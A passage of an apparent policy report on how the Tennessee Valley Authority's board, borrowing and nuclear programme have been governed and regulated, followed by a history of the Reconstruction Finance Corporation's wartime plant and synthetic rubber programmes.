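The TVA's bylaws allowed the remaining directors to continue operations that the board had established while it had a quorum, but not to start new programmes or change the TVA's direction. Power stations kept running, and managers could still use authority the board had already given them. Before her dismissal, Moore had objected to the board's delegation of decisions on capital spending, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board*. Such delegation matters more when a board lacks a quorum, because nobody can withdraw it.

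Simon Mahan, who headed a renewable energy association, expected the dismissals to slow the TVA down, the opposite of what the senators wanted. In WUNC's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members*, he said that the lights would stay on but that long-term planning would pause while data centres and factories were moving into the valley. Even Capito (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the TVA, said that the region might need 30 to 80 percent more generating capacity within a decade and that the board needed a quorum to make the necessary investments.

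Trump waited three months before naming replacements. He nominated four people on 1 July and a fifth, Arthur Graham, on 16 July. Senators Blackburn and Hagerty welcomed the three nominees from Tennessee as "competent and visionary" and said the Biden-era board had "failed to meet the moment" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Senators Blackburn and Hagerty Praise President Trump's TVA Nominees*, 2025).

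Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, took the opposite view at the October hearing. In his *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Whitehouse*, he accused Trump of ending a convention that both parties should have seats on the board. He called the nominees cronies, asked what experience they had in energy, and predicted that they would keep expensive, polluting plants open to please political donors. A year later, *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reported that four nominees had given money to Blackburn and other Republicans while the Senate was considering their nominations.

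Whitehouse's complaint about experience was unfair. Graham had regulated utilities in Florida for 15 years. Mitch Graves had spent nearly a decade on the board of Memphis's public utility, and Randy Jones had spent 17 years on the electricity board of Guntersville, Alabama. Only Jeff Hagood, a lawyer and businessman, had no comparable background. The complaint about party balance is stronger, although that convention had no basis in the TVA Act.

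The Senate confirmed these four on 18 December by 53 votes to 43, as part of a larger group of nominees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Senate confirms four TVA board members* (2025). It did not confirm the fifth nominee, Lee Beaman. The American Public Power Association reported on 12 January 2026 that the four had taken their oaths and restored the quorum. The board had lacked one since 1 April 2025.

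The energy plan took longer to recover. It was due in May 2025, but the board did not approve it until August 2026. The lost quorum explains only part of that delay, since the new board had a quorum for seven months before it voted. The plan calls for more gas plants to supply data centres. In *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark*, written for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, Barnes (2026) argued that politics and industry had influenced the plan more than household customers had.

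### The vote to keep two coal plants open

The board voted unanimously to keep burning coal at the Kingston and Cumberland plants in Tennessee at the new directors' first quarterly meeting, on 11 February 2026, a month after they took their oaths. The plants have capacities of 1.4 and 2.4 gigawatts. An earlier board had decided to close both and replace them with gas. Kingston was due to close by the end of 2027, while Cumberland was due to close the first of its two units in 2026 and the second by the end of 2028. The TVA will still build the new gas plants, each of 1.4 gigawatts, on the same sites.

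Tom Rice, the chief financial officer, recommended the change. He said that demand for electricity had risen sharply, that the government had declared an energy emergency, and that the outlook for coal regulation had changed. He also told the board that keeping the plants fitted its legal duty to plan for the lowest cost. The TVA added that coal had supplied 14 percent of the region's power at the peak of a winter storm on 27 January.

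Rice credited Trump and his National Energy Dominance Council with making the decision possible. Trump announced it the same day at a White House event, where the chair of the National Coal Council gave him a trophy for championing coal. Whitehouse had predicted something close to this in October. But the vote does not show that the new directors ignored the TVA's interests, since demand was growing and the board, which voted unanimously, still included two Biden appointees, Bobby Klein and Wade White.

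The dismissals probably affected when the board changed its policy more than whether it did. Filling the three empty seats would have left Trump's appointees in a minority of three to six. But Ritch's term was due to end in May 2025, and those of Moore, Geer and Klein in 2026. If the Senate had confirmed his nominees, Trump could have had a majority by the second half of 2026 without dismissing anyone, more than a year before Kingston was due to close. He got his majority several months sooner by dismissing three directors, but the TVA first spent nine months with a board that could not make major decisions.

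He gained less on the reactor that the senators had wanted to speed up. Federal regulators have since granted a construction permit, but in November 2026 the TVA had "not yet decided" whether to build the reactor (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

### Lower pay and a new chief executive

Trump returned to executive pay in March 2026, this time without dismissing anyone. The White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) told the board to limit every employee's total compensation, including bonuses, to $500,000. The TVA Act requires the board to base pay on a yearly survey of similar jobs, and the memorandum told directors to give government salaries more weight in it. They had to adopt the limit only "as appropriate and if consistent with" the survey's results. Camacho (2026),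 in *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%*, noted that this left the decision to a board that now had a majority of Trump appointees.

In early April, Moul announced that he would retire on 1 July. ExchangeMonitor's *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer* (2026) noted that the limit would have cut his roughly $5 million pay by 90 percent, but did not report that he was leaving because of it. According to Energy Central, by the end of May the TVA had cut 15 executive posts, stopped a retirement plan and frozen executive pay. The TVA still planned to follow the market median rather than adopt a fixed limit.

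The board named Mike Skaggs, a retired TVA nuclear executive, as interim chief executive in April and made him permanent on 12 November 2026. His salary is $500,000, plus up to $499,000 in performance pay. Dassow (2026), in *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*, reported that this was the lowest package for any TVA chief executive since the post began in 2006. It could still exceed Trump's limit, which counts bonuses. In 2020 Trump had demanded a chief executive paid $500,000, but did not get one by dismissing two directors. A board with a majority of his appointees gave him most of what he wanted within months.

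Skaggs now shares the leadership with Rice, who became president in November while remaining chief financial officer. According to Everett's *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (2026), Skaggs advises the board on strategy and major capital decisions, while Rice runs daily operations and reports to both Skaggs and the board. Graves has chaired the board since March, after Bill Renick resigned in February, according to the Daily Memphian's *Memphian named TVA board chair* (2026).

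Renick's departure left six directors, and the terms of at least two of them, Graham and Klein, ended in May 2026. Unless the Senate confirms them again, both must leave when the session of Congress ends, putting the board below five. On 3 December Trump nominated four people, including Nelwyn Inman, a Chattanooga lawyer. An earlier Chattanooga Times Free Press article, linked in the paper's *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026), forecast that the TVA would probably lose its quorum again in January 2027, this time without any dismissals.

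## The Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear programme and its regulators

The TVA's directors depend on the President for their jobs but not on Congress for annual funding. Since 1959 the TVA has paid for power stations by selling bonds and electricity, and its own board sets the electricity price. In the 1960s and 1970s the TVA used this freedom to start one of the largest nuclear programmes in the country. It planned 17 reactors, seven of which run today.

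### Bonds instead of appropriations

By the 1950s the valley was using more electricity than its rivers could supply, and the TVA had to ask Congress for money to build coal-fired plants. Political opponents held up the appropriations. On 6 August 1959 President Eisenhower signed a law adding section 15d to the TVA Act, which lets the TVA sell bonds and repay them from its electricity revenue. The United States does not guarantee the bonds, as the TVA tells investors in *Debt and Other Obligations*.

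The TVA also had to repay $1 billion that taxpayers had put into its power system. By September 2010 it had repaid all but $70 million, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *History, Status, and Alternatives* (2011).

Congress controlled the TVA's total borrowing by capping its outstanding bonds. The cap began at $750 million and had reached $5 billion by the early 1970s. *Public Law 94-139* (1975) tripled it to $15 billion, an increase the TVA had proposed, according to a Treasury letter in the Ford Library (1975). *Public Law 96-97* (1979) doubled it to $30 billion, and Congress has not changed it since.

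The TVA's freedom over prices is more unusual than its power to borrow. In most states a private utility must ask a commission to approve its rates, and the commission can refuse to let it charge customers for a wasteful investment, which leaves the shareholders with the loss. No commission reviews the TVA's rates, and it has no shareholders. The TVA Act requires the board to cover its costs and otherwise keep rates as low as feasible. If the board builds something the TVA does not need, it can raise rates to pay for it or leave the debt to later customers.

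### Seventeen reactors

The TVA began building its first nuclear plant, Browns Ferry in northern Alabama, in 1966. Demand for electricity had grown quickly for decades, and the TVA's forecasters expected this to continue. Between 1970 and 1974 the TVA set out to build 17 reactors at seven sites. Its first reactor began commercial operation in August 1974.

On 22 March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set fire to the foam that sealed them. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including some that controlled emergency cooling. Operators managed to shut down both running reactors safely, but the plant produced no power for over a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, had opened two months before the fire. It later wrote new fire-protection rules for the whole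 industry. The fire did not slow the TVA's expansion, and Congress tripled the authority's bond cap eight months later.

The average cost of the TVA's electricity rose fivefold between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, and customers used far less than forecast. Construction costs were also rising, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to stricter safety rules. Congress nonetheless doubled the cap on the TVA's borrowing that October, mainly to pay for reactors. The TVA Office of the Inspector General later pointed out that the TVA then abandoned many of the projects the extra borrowing would have financed.

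In 1981 the board suspended work at Phipps Bend in Tennessee and slowed construction everywhere else. By the end of 1984 it had cancelled eight reactors at Phipps Bend, Hartsville and Yellow Creek. In 1988 it stopped work on two more at Bellefonte in Alabama.

### The shutdown of 1985

By 1985 the TVA had five working reactors, three at Browns Ferry and two at Sequoyah, near Chattanooga. That year it shut down all of them because of safety concerns. At Sequoyah, for example, the TVA could not show that essential electrical equipment would keep working in an accident. The TVA chose to shut the reactors down, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided when they could restart. Sequoyah was out of service for about three years. The Browns Ferry reactors returned in 1991, 1995 and 2007.

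Some employees had tried to report problems before the shutdown. William DeFord, who worked in quality assurance, spoke to NRC inspectors about Sequoyah in 1980, and the TVA then moved him to a lesser job. The Labor Department ruled that this was illegal retaliation, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding in 1983. In 1985 workers at Watts Bar, an unfinished plant in Tennessee, reported thousands of concerns to an outside firm that the TVA had hired to interview them. That December members of the TVA's own nuclear safety staff told an NRC commissioner that Watts Bar did not meet federal quality-assurance rules. The employees best placed to see the faults needed somebody outside the TVA to tell, because the TVA would have to pay to correct them and its directors were also its managers.

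GAO's *TVA Nuclear Power* (1986), written at Congress's request several years after the main decisions, examined how the shutdown and slower construction would affect customers' bills.

### Watts Bar and Bellefonte

The TVA started building two reactors at Watts Bar in 1973. The first began operating in May 1996 and was the last commercial reactor an American utility completed in the twentieth century. The TVA resumed work on the second in October 2007, expecting to spend about $2.5 billion. It spent about $4.7 billion, and the reactor entered commercial service in October 2016. The part-time board had approved this project, so separating the directors from the managers had not prevented a large overrun.

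Bellefonte has never produced any electricity. At the end of the 1990s the TVA still carried $6.3 billion on its books for Bellefonte's two reactors and the second one at Watts Bar, and had not charged customers for any of it. GAO recorded in 2001, thirteen years after work at Bellefonte had stopped, that the TVA classed all three reactors as "deferred" instead of cancelled. An owner can keep the cost of a deferred plant out of its rates for as long as it might still finish the plant, but once it cancels the plant, somebody must pay for the loss. In 2016 the TVA agreed to sell the Bellefonte site for $111 million, but the sale fell through.

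This treatment also helps explain how the TVA could keep up the rate freeze that Marvin Runyon had begun. GAO reported in 1995 that the TVA had $14 billion in nuclear assets that produced nothing and that its rates did not cover. This was equal to more than half of its debt. Customers during the freeze paid less than their electricity system cost, and later customers would have to make up the difference.

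### Who could stop the spending

The NRC had the most power over the TVA, but used it mainly on safety, where it kept reactors shut for years. Environmental law also required the NRC to consider whether the valley needed the electricity before permitting a new plant, but it approved several reactors that the TVA later cancelled for lack of demand. Even on safety, its strongest action came ten years after the Browns Ferry fire.

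Lenders had little reason to object. In the mid-1980s the TVA owed money to the Federal Financing Bank, a Treasury body that lends to federal agencies. When the TVA sold bonds to the public, the rating agencies gave them their top grade, mainly because of the TVA's links to the government. GAO warned in 1995 that the government might have to pay some of the debt.

Customers could not take the TVA to a rate commission, and most had no other supplier. Federal law partly protected the TVA from competition. But customers could use less electricity, and when they did, the TVA no longer had a case for the new reactors. This check did not depend on the charter. It was the first to have a large effect, but only after the TVA had spent billions.

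Customers gained another kind of influence in the late 1990s, when Congress was considering opening electricity markets to competition. Many local utilities had long-term contracts with the TVA that could expire around 2007. In July 1997 the TVA published a plan to raise rates and halve its debt by then, and GAO linked the date to the contracts' possible expiry and the expected competition. Competition never arrived in the form the TVA had feared, and the plan failed.

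Congress capped the bonds the TVA could issue, but the cap did not restrain the TVA while Congress kept raising it. It began to matter in the 1990s, when the debt approached $30 billion. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the nuclear programme and the growing debt in March 1994, and members of Congress requested the GAO's 1995 report. The TVA announced that it would not finish three of its reactors without an outside partner to share the cost. It also set itself a debt limit $2 billion to $3 billion below the legal one, according to *TVA's debt limit*, an article from Louisiana State University. Its debt and similar obligations peaked at more than $27 billion in 1996.

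Congress set the cap at $30 billion in 1979, and inflation has tightened it since without a further vote. By 2010, matching the original borrowing power would have taken more than $90 billion. The TVA's managers have argued for replacing the cap with a test of whether revenue can cover debt payments, as private lenders might use. That test would better measure whether the TVA can repay. But the board sets its own rates and could pass the test by raising them, while it cannot get around a fixed cap so easily.

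The TVA found a partial way round its fixed debt cap. In a lease-leaseback, it leased a power plant to investors for a large sum in advance and rented it back over many years. This worked much like a loan but did not count towards the cap. In 2003 GAO suggested that Congress consider clarifying whether such deals should count. In September 2010 the TVA had $23.4 billion of ordinary debt and another $2.2 billion in leasebacks and advance payments from customers.

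Outside auditors described all this accurately but could not force a change. Craven Crowell, the TVA's chairman in the 1990s, said he would resist GAO's pressure to raise rates. He told *Public Utilities Fortnightly* that the size of the debt mattered less than the TVA's ability to manage it. GAO's *Response to Questions From September 22 1999 Hearing* correctly predicted that the TVA would miss its target for halving the debt. Debt and similar obligations fell by only $975 million between 1997 and 2003, because the TVA used money meant for repayment to cover running costs and construction. It then planned to cut them by $3.4 billion between 2004 and 2010 but fell $3.1 billion short. In *Shedding light on Tennessee Valley Authority debt* (2017), GAO found that the TVA had not published required information on its progress with debt and pensions.

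### The comparison with private utilities

Private companies made many of the same mistakes. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled roughly half of them. The TVA abandoned ten of its 17, which is somewhat worse but not unusual. Reactors that American utilities began in the late 1960s and the 1970s cost on average about three times the first estimates. Demand forecasts were wrong across the industry, so it is hard to blame the TVA's forecasting errors on its being a public corporation.

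At the TVA, customers bore the cost and no investor lost anything, whereas investors in private utilities bore some of the losses. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 because of the cost of its Seabrook reactor, and its shareholders lost most of their money. State commissions refused to let several other companies recover billions of dollars from customers. These penalties came after the money had been spent, but they gave the surviving companies a strong reason not to order more reactors.

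Lenders expected the federal government to back the TVA, and the TVA could set its own prices in a protected market. These advantages made it financially safer than the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of local public utilities with no federal owner. The Washington system abandoned two reactors and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and its bondholders suffered heavy losses.

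### How strictly governments regulate their own bodies

The NRC and the TVA are both federal bodies, which raises a general doubt about whether one can control the other. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977) whether one agency can change another's behaviour, and their answer was mostly no. The TVA was one of their main examples. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, summarises the four obstacles they described:

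- A regulator cannot cut off another agency's money, and the TVA raises its own.
- Public bodies have competing goals. Wilson and Rachal thought the TVA polluted more than most private utilities because its mission was cheap power.
- A regulator has no control over another agency's staff, budget or structure.
- Each agency can find allies elsewhere in government, and courts are reluctant to settle disputes between two parts of the executive branch.

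In "Can the Government Regulate Itself?" (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation might do better to leave businesses in private hands.

Koppell objected that Wilson and Rachal had not examined any regulated private companies. Regulators struggle with those too, and without a comparison, the examples could equally show that governments cannot regulate anyone. Koppell compared a small number of published case studies of public and private bodies and found no dramatic difference, though the role of the courts and the relationship between regulators and the bodies they regulated did differ.

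*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities using federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. The comparison controlled for facility size or type, past violations, the local population, the state and the year.

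| Outcome | Public compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
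| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The air results look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals had a serious air violation in a typical year, and public ownership raised that share by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every type of facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weaker on enforcement than on violations, since only the result for fines is clearly distinguishable from chance.

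Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by arguing that public bodies find it harder to comply than companies do, and that regulators find it harder to punish them. A public manager needs political support to raise the money for compliance, while a private one can more easily pass the cost on to customers. A regulator can threaten to shut down a company but not a city's water supply, and any fine on a public body is paid by the public the regulator is supposed to protect. Public bodies are also more likely to win relief from politicians.

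Only part of this fits the TVA, which can raise rates without outside approval. Local governments owned most of the public power plants in the study, and only 15 were federal. The study is therefore good evidence that public ownership weakens compliance somewhat, but little evidence of how large the effect is in a large federal corporation. Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability in other ways (Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

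Congress has acted to relieve the TVA of burdens imposed by environmental laws. In 1974 it passed a bill allowing the TVA to defer or cancel up to $430 million of its payments to the government to offset the cost of pollution controls. The TVA urged President Ford to sign the bill, but the Treasury, the Office of Management and Budget and others advised him not to. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the TVA from completing the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the reservoir threatened the snail darter, a small endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish.

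But regulators sometimes pressed the TVA hard. In 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it at most three years to comply fully with sulphur rules at all 12 of its large coal-fired stations, according to *EPA gives TVA a hard time on sulfur rules*. Because the TVA conducts its own lawsuits, another agency could sue it without the Justice Department representing both sides. The campaign group EIP pointed out that a federal appeals court had invited the EPA to sue. In 2011 the TVA agreed to close at least 18 of its 59 coal-fired units in a settlement with the EPA, four states and three environmental groups. As outsiders to the federal government, the states and groups had no reason to spare a federal corporation.

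A count of violations can also leave out the most serious failures. On 22 December 2008 a dike collapsed at the TVA's Kingston coal plant and released 1.1 billion gallons of wet coal ash over 300 acres and into two rivers. The clean-up took until 2015 and cost more than $1 billion. Several of the clean-up workers became ill and some died. An engineering firm found that the storage pond had several design faults, and in 2012 a federal court held the TVA liable. There were no federal standards for storing coal ash at the time of the collapse, so no federal regulator was responsible for checking the pond.

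### The Clinch River reactor

In September 2026 the NRC approved a permit for the TVA to build a new type of reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The 300-megawatt reactor, designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, is the first commercial small modular reactor of that design to receive a construction permit in the United States. Small modular reactors are meant to be quicker to build than conventional ones because factories can make more of the parts. The review took 14 months, four months less than the NRC had scheduled. The TVA will need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026).

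The NRC's chairman presented the speed as evidence of a "new NRC", which is carrying out presidential orders to streamline its work. A faster review is not necessarily weaker, and the NRC's staff found that the application met every requirement. But the regulator is now less independent of the President than it was in 1985. Donald Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, two months after removing the TVA's chairman.

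The TVA has been more cautious about money this time, although the Department of Energy awarded it a $400 million grant for small reactors in December 2025. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported that the TVA has set no date for construction and is still negotiating with companies over how to share the costs. Mike Skaggs, the chief executive, said the priority was to ensure that people in the valley "do not shoulder the costs of first‑of‑a‑kind technology". A reactor of the same design is already under construction at Darlington in Canada, so the TVA can wait to see what it costs.

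## The Reconstruction Finance Corporation and its wartime subsidiaries

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) borrowed far more than the Tennessee Valley Authority, and it left private companies to run most of what it paid for, whereas the Authority ran the power stations it built. President Herbert Hoover proposed the RFC in December 1931 as an emergency lender to banks, railways and agriculture, and signed the law creating it the following month. He expected it to close within two years, but it lasted into the 1950s and lent some $40 billion, according to *When the Government Owned Factories*, a history in the policy journal American Affairs.

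The government owned all of the RFC, and the President appointed its directors with the Senate's consent. The RFC did not depend on yearly appropriations, because Congress let it borrow on the full credit of the United States up to a generous ceiling. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) describes this as a more flexible power to spend than Congress itself had. But the law required "reasonable assurance" that borrowers would repay.

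Jesse Jones, a property developer and banker from Houston, chaired the RFC from 1933 to 1939. He then supervised it as Federal Loan Administrator, and in 1940 he also became Secretary of Commerce.

### The amendment of June 1940

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, Franklin Roosevelt called for at least 50,000 military aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 aircraft of all kinds since the Wright brothers' first flight. Manufacturers did not want to pay for factories that might stand empty when the emergency ended.

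Two RFC lawyers, Clifford Durr and Hans Klagsbrunn, drafted a bill to widen the corporation's powers. Klagsbrunn added wording about factories and equipment on his own initiative, and described it to Jones as a "shotgun in the corner". U.S. Congress' *Public, No. 664* (1940), which became law on 25 June, allowed the RFC to create new corporations that could stockpile materials, build plants and lease them to private companies. The new corporations could also make weapons themselves if the President found it necessary. Each new corporation required a request from the Federal Loan Administrator and the President's approval, but no further approval from Congress.

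Senator Robert Taft of Ohio objected that a corporation created by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) would be "gone forever from the care of Congress". The RFC created four in 1940: the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), the Rubber Reserve Company, the Metals Reserve Company and the Defense Supplies Corporation. It already had four subsidiaries from the Depression, including the one later known as Fannie Mae. In 1941 Congress widened the new corporations' powers but barred the RFC from creating more after 1 July 1943, and the *Government Corporation Control Act* (1945) later ended the practice.

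The subsidiaries had little independence from the RFC. According to White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (1949), the DPC's board consisted of the RFC's five directors, general counsel, and chief auditor, along with Jones and the DPC's own vice president. It had no outside directors, and the auditor helped govern a company whose accounts he would normally check.

### How the Defense Plant Corporation built a factory

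The RFC first tried an ordinary loan. It offered to lend the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. The company would repay the loan only out of the price of engines sold to the Army and Navy, and would then keep the plant. Durr protested that the company would risk nothing and receive a factory at public expense. Curtiss-Wright refused the loan anyway, because orders might stop and because the repayments would have counted towards a legal limit on its profits.

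Durr proposed instead that the government own the plants and lease them out. A project usually began with a request from the War Department, the Navy or a civilian production agency, and the DPC did not judge whether the country needed the plant. The requesting agency often signed a "take-out agreement", paying part of the cost immediately and promising the rest as Congress appropriated the money. This let the agency's funds support up to two and a half times as much construction as they would have if it had built the plants directly.

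The DPC then paid for the plant, kept legal title to it and leased it to a manufacturer. In the first lease, in September 1940, the car company Packard agreed to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, a third of them for the United States and the rest for Britain. The DPC provided $8 million for machinery and Britain provided $16 million. Packard owed the DPC $1,500 in rent for each engine delivered to the American government. At full output, this came to about $400,000 a month, enough to recover the $8 million in 20 months.

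Packard could include this rent in the price of the engines, so the military ultimately paid it and the money moved from one part of the government to another. Other leases charged only a nominal rent.

Packard also had an option to buy the machinery, but only as a whole. The price was the original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus either 10 percent depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever left the higher price. After four years, Packard would have had to pay at least $6.1 million with simple interest, even if the rent had already covered the cost twice. In the First World War, by contrast, many contractors had included the cost of new plants in the prices they charged the government and then kept the plants.

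About a quarter of the DPC's investment came with no option to buy. This included the plants for synthetic rubber, magnesium and aluminium smelting, and a large steelworks in Utah. White explains that in some cases the government wanted to decide the plants' future after the war, and in others the operator did not want to buy.

The War Department telephoned its requests to the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) in the morning, the DPC's lawyers had contracts ready by the end of the day, and the company could have its money the next day. By 1945 the DPC had spent about $9.2 billion on more than 2,300 projects in 46 states and overseas, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. It owned 10 to 12 percent of U.S. industrial capacity.

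American Affairs also credits the DPC with about two-thirds of the industrial capacity added around the war years. This is too high. White attributes that share of the total spending, about $25 billion, to all direct government financing, which makes the DPC's own share a little over a third.

Federal auditors later found "excessive disregard of cost" in the projects of the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC). The agencies that chose the projects had little reason to economise with the DPC's money, and the DPC did not collect current reports on what the plants produced and sold. Its accounts were so poor that nobody could determine how much it had invested in each plant. When operators returned their plants after the war, the DPC could not be sure it had recovered everything it had paid for.

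### Synthetic rubber

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations. The United States lost 97 percent of its supply of natural rubber, which it needed for tyres, hoses and many other goods. It had used about 781,000 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) in 1941, and its stockpile peaked at 634,000 in April 1942.

American companies knew how to make synthetic rubber. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to Buna S, which the German company IG Farben had developed from butadiene and styrene. In August 1940 a government committee recommended building plants to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Jones reduced this to 40,000 tons, and in early 1941 cut it again to four pilot plants making 2,500 tons each. That May William Knudsen, the head of the government's production office, pressed Jones to restore the 40,000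 tons, and he agreed. After Pearl Harbor the target rose in stages to about 800,000 tons.

Competing companies also had to share their patents. On 19 December 1941 the Attorney General exempted them from antitrust law for this purpose, and in February 1942 the four largest rubber companies agreed to use a common recipe, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. The government eventually built 51 plants for about $700 million. It leased them to rubber, oil and chemical companies for a dollar a year, paid the operating costs and bought the product.

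Patent pooling allowed production to start without long negotiations and limited the royalties the government owed. But Solo (1959) explained in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, that pooling gave companies little reason to improve their methods. The Rubber Reserve Company paid butadiene producers their costs plus a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound. A producer that adopted a rival's better process might have to hand over some of its royalty, while the savings went to the government. Producers that needed technical information from one another had to ask for it through a single consultant, who also arbitrated patent disputes and had another part-time job running a research institute.

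The United States made only about 230 tons of Buna S, the general-purpose synthetic rubber, in 1941. In mid-1942, completed plants at Goodyear and Goodrich were still running at 10 percent of capacity for lack of butadiene. Total synthetic rubber output reached 217,000 tons in 1943, little more than a third of the 596,000 tons planned, and about 770,000 tons in 1944. In 1945 the butadiene plants produced enough for about 725,000 tons of Buna S.

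The shortfall in 1943 came mainly from the choice of raw material. Butadiene can be made from petroleum or alcohol, and the Rubber Reserve Company had relied mostly on petroleum, as Standard Oil had proposed. The petroleum plants used largely untested processes and competed with aviation fuel for materials and labour. Alcohol plants supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene that year, and some later ran at about twice their rated capacity. Solo concluded that, for the purposes of the war, nearly all the spending on petroleum plants had been wasted.

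This judgement benefits from hindsight. In early 1942 much of the country's industrial alcohol was made from Cuban molasses, which German submarines could intercept, and butadiene made from petroleum was expected to be cheaper. By 1945 butadiene cost 10.5 cents a pound from petroleum and 41 cents from alcohol. The oil companies' advice may have been reasonable, but the Rubber Reserve Company had almost no technical staff of its own and was poorly placed to question it.

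The government kept most of the plants for a decade after the war. A 1953 law set up a commission to sell them, and in January 1955 it recommended selling plants that could make about 690,000 tons of Buna S and 90,000 tons of butyl, another synthetic rubber. Industry took over the plants that year. The commission accepted the highest bids and reported recovering about 99 percent of the plants' estimated replacement cost after depreciation. The companies already operating the plants had an advantage in the bidding because they had trained staff and had been free to add their own patented processes.

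Canada, whose industry was smaller, instead put its rubber plant into a state company, Polymer Corporation, which gradually replaced its private operators with its own employees. Polymer developed profitable specialised products and paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. Solo thought a single company of this kind would have had too much monopoly power in the United States, but that the model could have worked for part of the American industry. The comparison suggests that the American programme's weak incentives came from its contracts with operators, not from government ownership.

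### Jesse Jones and Henry Wallace

Jones was proud of the RFC's repayment record and liked to negotiate large deals himself. In June 1941 the DPC's staff had almost agreed a contract with Reynolds Metals, a newcomer to aluminium production. Jones took over and spent a week in talks with the chairman of Alcoa, until then the country's only producer of raw aluminium. He agreed to let Alcoa build all 600 million pounds of the planned new capacity, of which Reynolds would operate only 100 million. If demand fell, the government's plants would have to cut production by twice as much as Alcoa's own.

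A Senate committee found that the contract had few safeguards for the government and favoured Alcoa too much. The negotiations and the dispute that followed also caused months of delay, and less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Durr resigned in October 1941 after Jones gave similarly generous terms to Bethlehem Steel.

Jones was equally careful with money when buying natural rubber. He capped the price the Rubber Reserve Company would pay and refused to cover the modest cost of sending rubber by rail from San Francisco, so ships lost time sailing on to New York. Field has estimated that stockpiling could have replaced the entire wartime output of synthetic rubber for about $780 million: $600 million for three billion pounds at 20 cents a pound, and $180 million for storage. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about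 $2.2 billion.

Field's estimate assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents despite much larger purchases. Jones argued that higher bids would have led growers to hold back rubber, hoping for still better prices. But growers had a lot of spare capacity, and Jones could have threatened to build synthetic plants if they withheld supplies. Even at twice the price, the stockpile would have cost less than the synthetic programme.

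Few people could overrule Jones. Congress admired him, and he had already survived two attempts by Roosevelt to remove him. In September 1942, after a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch criticised the rubber programme's divided leadership, Roosevelt appointed a separate rubber director, but the Rubber Reserve Company still controlled construction and finance.

Vice President Henry Wallace headed the Board of Economic Warfare, which decided what materials the country should buy abroad but relied on the RFC's subsidiaries to pay for them. In June 1943 Wallace publicly accused Jones of obstructing these purchases, and Jones called the charges malicious. Roosevelt abolished Wallace's board the next month and moved the foreign purchasing subsidiaries out of Jones's control.

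In January 1945 Roosevelt dismissed Jones as Secretary of Commerce to give Wallace the post. Many senators did not trust Wallace with the RFC, so Congress separated it from the Commerce Department before the Senate confirmed him. Roosevelt could remove the man who controlled the RFC, but he could not freely choose a successor.

### The corporation or the war?

The RFC's legal powers changed little between 1940 and 1942, yet it worked much faster after Pearl Harbor. Jones stopped haggling over individual contracts, and the rubber target grew twentyfold. This suggests that the urgency of war mattered more than the corporate form. The military also guaranteed most of the demand, so the DPC did not have to find customers or predict what they would buy.

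The corporate form mattered most before Pearl Harbor, when military appropriations for factories were small. The War Department received its first $200 million for new facilities in June 1940 and needed all of it for arsenals. The DPC could borrow and start building other plants without waiting for Congress. By early March 1942 it had committed $4.8 billion, about half of what it eventually spent. By the end of that month, Congress had appropriated or authorised $137 billion for the military programme, so the DPC's ability to spend without an appropriation became much less valuable.

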